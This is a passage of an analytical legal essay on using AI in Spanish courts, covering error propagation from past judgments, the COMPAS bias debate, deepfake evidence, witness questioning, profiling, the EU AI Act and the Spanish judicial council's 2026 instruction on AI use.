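Nieva-Fenoll pointed out that a system drawing on old cases would have far more "experience" than any judge, but would also absorb the mistakes in those cases. Courts rarely discover a wrongful judgment unless something exposes it later. The undiscovered errors would then influence new cases, which he called a real disaster.

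Suppose judges decided 90% of a set of past cases correctly, and a system reaches the same result as they did in 95% of them. The system's accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if it disagreed with the judges only where they were right, to 95%, if it disagreed only where they were wrong. The developer would report 95% agreement either way, and in practice nobody would know how often the judges had been right.

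Adding more judgments to the data does not help. An appeal replaces one court's opinion with another's. DNA exonerations come closer to the truth, but they are rare and mostly involve crimes that leave biological traces. Researchers can stage events, as von Liszt did in Berlin, and know exactly what happened, but nobody in a staged event risks prison.

The damage depends on how the software uses old cases. If a court wrongly convicted a night manager in 2015, its judgment still describes something that could happen, so the software can safely draw a hypothesis from it. But if the software ranks hypotheses by how often courts have accepted them, past mistakes move the manager's guilt up the list, and a judge who follows the ranking adds another conviction to the data. A hypothesis generator should therefore list what each account predicts, as in the table above, without estimating how likely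 that account is.

### The warning from risk assessment

Judges and prisons already used risk-assessment software, which estimates whether someone will reoffend, to make decisions about detention, release and sentencing. Nieva-Fenoll considered two of these tools relatively uncontroversial: RisCanvi, used in Catalan prisons, and HART, used by police in England. He warned about COMPAS, which some American states use. It uses 137 criteria, and its manufacturer keeps the method secret as intellectual property. He concluded from the research that COMPAS was no more accurate than a human being and undoubtedly racist, and he suspected that its makers wanted this result.

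The suspicion goes beyond the evidence, and the charge of racism is more complicated than Nieva-Fenoll suggests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. But he also cites a *Washington Post* article, whose headline calls the bias "not that clear", in which Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

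Both findings can be true. Imagine a tool whose "high-risk" label means a 70% chance of reoffending and whose "low-risk" label means a 30% chance, whichever group a person belongs to. It labels 50 of the 100 people in one group high-risk, but only 20 of the 100 in another. In the first group, 50 people do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly labelled 15 of them (30%) high-risk. In the second, 62 do not reoffend, and it wrongly labelled 6 of them (about 10%). The labels mean the same in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are about three times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group.

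Nieva-Fenoll argued that if a tool leads to more convictions in one group and developers feed those convictions back into it, the tool will rate that group as even more dangerous. He called this the worst version of confirmation bias. His argument does not depend on how one defines fairness. Building a new tool would only restart the process, so he wanted jurists with firm democratic values to review such systems constantly alongside the programmers.

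Risk scores can also influence decisions about guilt. Nieva-Fenoll observed that a judge who is reasonably sure of someone's guilt may use the person's profile to become surer. Judges did this long before they had software. In 2014 an investigating judge in Santiago de Compostela recorded that a suspect had stayed calm during a police search until the officers approached the room where the crime supposedly took place, and had then broken down. A score calculated from 137 criteria looks far more scientific than an observation like this, but a high score for the night manager would not show whether a colleague knew her code.

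A human decision-maker is a weak safeguard if they just accept the score. Martín Diz describes a 2020 case about VioGén, the Spanish system that estimates the danger a violent partner poses. The officials responsible had applied its result with almost no assessment of their own. Spain's National High Court held that responsibility could not rest on the software alone and that a person had to evaluate the risk.

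### How other jurists answer

Nieva-Fenoll would automate procedures, but would let software decide only truly repetitive cases. Beyond that, he feared that programmers and whoever influences them would end up deciding cases instead of judges. Governments usually pay for court technology, so software could let the executive get around judicial independence. He also feared that an algorithm would undermine the presumption of innocence if it singled people out in advance by their characteristics. In his 2018 book, he had already ruled out replacing the judge, though he also observed that overworked judges lose touch with the lives they are judging and fall back on ideology.

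Most of the replies also accept AI as support for the judge but not as a substitute. Martín Diz calls this "hybrid justice", in which judges decide whether to use a tool, assess its result and explain in the judgment how much weight they gave it. Barona Vilar thinks that judge and machine might do better together than either would alone, but stresses that a judge makes a commitment to the parties and answers for the decision.

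One of Martín Diz's reasons for keeping a human judge is weak. He says that software lacks the insight a judge gains from a witness's gestures, reactions and manner of speaking. Research on lie detection suggests that this insight is worth very little, so its absence may be an advantage.

Martín Diz's argument about the presumption of innocence is stronger. He says that a court may not rely on an AI forecast influenced by a person's earlier convictions or by convictions in similar cases, because this would violate that presumption. He sees the same danger when investigators or judges use a biased tool to assess evidence. He is surely right about findings of guilt, since other people's convictions are no proof against this defendant. But his rule is too broad to apply to every forecast, because courts routinely consider a criminal record in sentencing and parole decisions. His objection also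 does not rule out software that only proposes accounts to test.

In *Smartjustice, process and evidence*, Suárez Xavier (2024) warned that if the same algorithm assesses the evidence at trial and on appeal, its errors could multiply and stay hidden until it is too late to challenge them. Judges might also escape blame by saying they had followed its recommendation. His *Justicia algorítmica y proceso civil* (2025) suggested using a different algorithm on appeal. He would still leave the decision to a judge, because he reads the constitutional right to a judge appointed by law as a right to a human judge.

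A second algorithm helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two tools each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1%. If both were trained on the same judgments, they may be wrong in largely the same cases, and their agreement will give the appeal court false confidence.

The same article suggests that AI could look for signs of deceit in a witness's intonation and body language, although its author had warned in 2024 that such signs might be incomplete or inaccurate. The earlier warning was better advice. An appeal court that wants an independent check would do better to ask for evidence that nobody examined at the trial, such as the safe's log for the week the manager was abroad.

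## 2023 to 2026: doubts about questioning witnesses, deepfakes and new rules

In 2022 Nieva Fenoll worried that governments would use court software to influence judges. A year later he was more worried about private companies. *Inteligencia artificial y justicia* (Nieva Fenoll, 2024) reprints an essay he first published in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The essay's subtitle is "will we lose control?"

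### Who should build the software

He imagines a company that runs the software for eviction cases and wants to buy up housing. It slows the cases down, small landlords give up and sell, and prices fall. Once the company owns enough property, it speeds evictions up again. A company could exploit debt claims in a similar way, because smaller competitors run out of money first if the courts take years to enforce them. Neither scheme requires anyone to falsify a judgment, so an auditor who read only the judgments might find nothing wrong. The scenarios are speculative, and he deliberately names no real case.

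Nieva Fenoll wants a public body to build the software instead. Its engineers and mathematicians would need the same guarantees of independence as judges, and the state would screen out fanatics. Parliament would pass a law, by a large majority, listing the cases where software may replace the judge and those where it never may. The body would also publish its algorithms, which private suppliers usually refuse to do. Software could handle simple, repetitive cases almost entirely on its own, provided a judge could stop the process when a case proved unusual.

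He did not extend this to witnesses. He thought the software could remind a judge of the *Daubert* criteria for expert evidence, or of the criteria in Statement Validity Assessment (SVA), a method that psychologists developed mainly for children's accounts of sexual abuse. But it must not produce an evaluation that the judge could copy. This matches the guided checklist of 2022, except that SVA bears on truthfulness, which he had treated in 2022 as beyond the reach of science for now. SVA's users look for features, such as unusual details and spontaneous corrections, that they expect more often in accounts of real experiences than in invented ones.

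He also rejected feeding every past judgment into a system like ChatGPT. He had already warned that such a system would inherit old errors, and he added that case law would stop developing. Instead, he proposed that judges fill in questionnaires about why they believed a witness or accepted an expert report. But he says in the same essay that judges often cannot explain why they decide as they do, so their answers might miss the real reasons.

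Spanish authorities have begun developing judicial AI without waiting for the questionnaires. By January 2026, several administrations were developing AI that drafts judgments, according to the Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a set of rules from the council that governs Spain's judges. In October, the justice minister said the government was working on a judicial AI that would be among the most advanced in the world, as reported in Código Cero's *Bolaños di na Coruña que o Goberno traballa nunha IA xudicial* (2026).

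Spain may therefore get the public tool that Nieva Fenoll wanted, but not an independent one. The government is a party to many court cases, so a ministry could have the same motive as the imagined housing company. He acknowledges that George Orwell's Big Brother was a state, but replies that democracies have the means to prevent such a state. If so, outside checks and published algorithms provide the protection, and public ownership helps mainly by making them easier to demand.

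### Questioning as rhetoric

In his 2023 essay, Nieva-Fenoll mentions in passing that psychology has shown lawyers' questioning of witnesses to be a self-satisfied pantomime. He argues this in full in his 2025 article on whether criminal trials still make sense. Continental Europe took its style of questioning from English jury trials in the nineteenth century, by way of France. The English lawyers were trying to impress jurors who gave no reasons for their verdicts, and he thinks lawyers now try to impress judges in much the same way. Each side asks questions that frame the case in its favour, and a skilful lawyer can make any witness look like a liar.

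When von Liszt published his doubts in 1902, abolishing questioning would have left the criminal courts with almost no evidence. Courts now have recordings, phone data, financial records and better expert evidence, so Nieva-Fenoll wants them to question witnesses only when there is no other evidence. Even then, he prefers a cognitive interview for the key witnesses.

Psychologists developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s. A trained interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again and report everything, however trivial, and does not interrupt. The interviewer uses open prompts such as "Tell me everything you remember about the man" and avoids leading questions such as "He was wearing a red jacket, wasn't he?", which suggest the answer. Experiments have generally found that people recall more correct details in a cognitive interview but also make a few more errors.

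Good evidence supports what Nieva-Fenoll says about leading questions. In New Zealand, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne found that questions in the style of cross-examination made young children change correct answers as well as wrong ones. Von Liszt's experiment, Nieva-Fenoll's main historical authority, is weaker support because it did not test how lawyers' questions affect people's memories.

His rule is too strict, though, because records often need a person to explain them. Phone data can place a phone near a robbery, but somebody has to say who was carrying it, and the defence must be able to ask how they know. He wrote in 2012 that a judge who is present can usefully ask about doubtful points. Courts could allow questions in all cases, as long as each one seeks or checks a specific fact.

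The European Convention on Human Rights also gives defendants the right to examine the witnesses against them or have someone else do so. Canzio (2026), in *Indagini e giudizio fra regolamento (UE) 2024/1689 (AI Act)*, treats dialogue as the method by which a fair criminal trial gathers and weighs evidence. A cognitive interview can allow such dialogue. Since 2021, Spanish courts have had to record the testimony of children under 14 before trial in many serious cases, and they may have psychologists put the parties' questions to the child. They could use a similar procedure for adults.

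It is less clear how to deal with liars, because a cognitive interview helps honest witnesses remember but does not expose dishonest ones. Under Nieva-Fenoll's rule, courts would also hear witnesses mostly when there was nothing to check their answers against.

In an undated blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights in the Judicial Process*, Nieva-Fenoll imagines a trial run entirely by AI. He expects questioning to disappear from civil cases because nobody can really tell whether a person is lying. But a witness whose honesty is unknown can still help the court find evidence, for example by saying where a contract is kept.

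### Software that scores the answers

If lawyers' questions distort testimony, software that scores the answers is scoring unreliable evidence. Suppose a lawyer's question leads a witness to sincerely remember the robber wearing a red jacket. A perfect lie detector would correctly show that she is not lying, even if the jacket was blue.

The guided checklist's entries on coherence and opportunistic remarks are more exposed to this problem than most of the others. Nieva-Fenoll's 2025 argument implies that these two entries should count for little when the testimony is given in court. The judge would do better to fill them in from a recording of the first interview.

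### Fake recordings

Nieva-Fenoll would rely less on testimony and more on documents and recordings, but AI has made these easy to fake. He points out that making deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or documents) no longer takes a specialised program, because ChatGPT can produce many of them. Judges may lose most of the documents in a case if they exclude everything suspicious, and trials may become unworkable if they send everything to an expert. He wants a fairly quick way to detect fakes and a legal requirement that phone and camera manufacturers build in some guarantee of authenticity.

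Judges can't rely on their own eyes to detect deepfakes any more than they can to assess witnesses. *Deepfakes y prueba digital en la violencia doméstica*, which draws on interviews with eight magistrates, reports that the magistrates found deepfakes more credible than authentic material. Eight people are too few to show how judges in general perform, but the result is a reason for concern.

Software has also had trouble detecting deepfakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. The open-source detectors' scores on a standard measure fell from their levels on earlier benchmarks, by about half for video and almost as much for audio. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so a court needs to know how a detector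 performs on the kind of fake alleged in its case.

A camera can avoid some of this guesswork by attaching a cryptographic signature when it records. Any later change to the file breaks the signature. An intact signature would therefore show that the file came unaltered from a particular device, though two people could still have staged the quarrel in front of it. Many genuine recordings will also lack a signature because they come from older devices or an app compressed them.

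Deepfakes also make it easier for guilty people to claim that a genuine recording is fake. If courts excluded every suspicious recording, these people could keep genuine evidence out by making that claim. A court should ask for a specific reason to doubt the recording, and then look for the original file, footage from other cameras or phone data that fits it. Nieva-Fenoll recommends looking for the same kind of corroboration when assessing witnesses.

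### Crimes with no other evidence

Some crimes leave no recordings or other traces. Nieva-Fenoll writes that courts can go on trusting the judge's intuition in these cases, but he expects the public to stop accepting that eventually. That change does not seem close, since the magistrates in the deepfake study still called the victim's testimony the "queen of proofs".

His 2025 article makes a proposal for the hardest cases, in which the victim is the only witness. He objects that an acquittal can brand the victim a liar, while a conviction on weak evidence can imprison an innocent person. When a court has to acquit but someone has clearly suffered a crime, he proposes that the court order restorative measures, such as psychological support, money and help finding work.

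This works well when nobody knows who committed the crime. Nieva-Fenoll takes the idea from armed conflicts, where a family may know that soldiers killed their son but not which soldiers. It works less well when two people disagree about whether one of them consented to sex, because the court does not know whether there was a crime. A state could still offer support without deciding that question, but a court that announced there was a victim would imply that the acquitted defendant was guilty.

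### A machine for petty cases

In the article's most radical passage about AI, Nieva-Fenoll says that courts now hardly judge thefts, minor assaults, small frauds, drink-driving and similar offences individually. The defendant often accepts the charge, nobody investigates beyond what the police supply, and the judge issues a judgment from a template. He writes that AI could reproduce this perfectly and, with good programming, might even judge without bias and more predictably.

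He raises the idea as a question without committing to it. He calls letting a machine judge crimes a psychologically and socially "brutal" step, then suggests that rehabilitation and reparation may matter more in such cases than the verdict. He does not mention AI judgment in his conclusions.

The hope of unbiased judgment is also hard to reconcile with his warning about inherited errors. Suppose courts convict in 95 of every 100 petty cases. A program that convicted everyone would agree with the judges 95% of the time, but it would also convict the five people they acquitted. Research he cites in the same article shows that some innocent people plead guilty, so training the program on guilty pleas would not help.

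"Good programming" would therefore have to mean explicit rules, as he wanted in 2023, rather than imitation of past judgments. Even then, the police would supply the facts. If two neighbourhoods had 100 shoplifters each, but the police patrolled one more heavily, they might catch 40 there and only 20 in the other. A program that decided every case correctly would add no bias of its own, but it would still convict twice as many people in the first neighbourhood because of the heavier patrols.

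A more useful program would look for petty cases that do not fit the template, such as a theft charge with no evidence that the goods left the shop. It could send those to a judge with time to read them.

### Profiles are not proof

Nieva-Fenoll is much firmer about profiling, which means classifying people by traits that supposedly indicate criminality. He accepts that some combinations of traits indicate a general risk of violence and may help the police look for suspects or a judge decide on release, but he thinks they can never replace proof that a particular person committed a particular act.

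The arithmetic supports him. In a city of 200,000 people, a profile that fits one person in 200 fits 1,000 people. If one of them committed a robbery, the profile greatly narrows the search, but it proves almost nothing against any particular person who fits it, because the chance that this person did it is only one in 1,000.

The EU set a similar limit in its 2024 AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. Nieva-Fenoll's argument, however, is mainly about past crimes, where the presumption of innocence already requires evidence linking the defendant to the act.

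### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act does not ban AI that helps to weigh evidence, but it treats several such uses as high-risk. These include polygraphs and similar tools, and systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, when used by police, prosecutors and other law enforcement bodies. A separate category covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

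The guided checklist would almost certainly fall into that last category. Its developer could try to use the exemption for purely preparatory tasks, but that exemption covers only systems that do not materially influence the decision, and the checklist's alerts are meant to influence how a judge assesses a witness. The checklist would still be lawful, but its developer would have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. Since it gives no verdict on the witness, accuracy would mean that its alerts are relevant and that any passage it quotes from the file is actually in it.

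In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives developers and courts more time to prepare.

The Act puts a police lie detector and a modest checklist for judges in the same broad class. Nieva-Fenoll distinguishes them more sharply, because the lie detector produces the conclusion that a judge using the checklist would still have to reach. Spain's rules for judges are closer to his view than the Act is.

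### What Spanish judges may do

Instruction 2/2026 of the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, which took effect on 30 January 2026, allows judges to use AI to search for law, analyse and organise case files, and prepare internal summaries. They may also use AI to draft judgments, but only if they ask for the draft, can change all of it and review it fully and critically. They may not delegate the evaluation of facts or evidence, or let AI results influence their independence "directly or indirectly". The instruction also forbids profiling, predicting behaviour and classifying people unless the law expressly authorises it.

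This rules out using AI to judge petty crimes. A credibility score for a witness would also be very hard to defend, because the software would both do part of the evaluation and classify a person.

The guided checklist should be lawful, because the judge makes each assessment. Read literally, the ban on indirect influence would cover even a reminder to check whether anyone had measured the distance. But the council allows AI to help judges understand a case, and any such help influences them somehow. The ban is therefore most sensibly read as allowing software to flag questions but not to push the judge toward an answer. The checklist's entries on alcohol and stress may count as health data, so its designers would need a clear legal basis for processing them.

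A judge could not simply build the checklist in ChatGPT, because judges may put case data only into systems that the justice administrations or the council provide. They may use other AI tools for preparation and study, but Delgado Martín explains in *Resumen de la Instrucción 2/2026* that this exception covers only openly available information. The council audits the administrations' systems. Because it is part of the judiciary, this partly answers the worry about a ministry's software.

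No audit can show whether a judge has really thought about a draft. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) discuss this problem in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association. Montalbán Losada, a judge in Murcia, fears that judges will keep signing their judgments while gradually losing intellectual authorship of them. A judge who completed the guided checklist before asking for a draft would at least give an appeal court something to compare the draft with.

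The Instruction does not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI, so the parties might never find out. Martín Diz considers disclosure essential to the right of defence. The Instruction warns judges that they may be held responsible for breaking the rules, but does not specify what happens to the judgment. In November 2026, El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales* still discussed the lack of a clear procedural framework. The AI Act will require anyone who uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about people to inform those people, but that duty, too, does not apply until December 2027.
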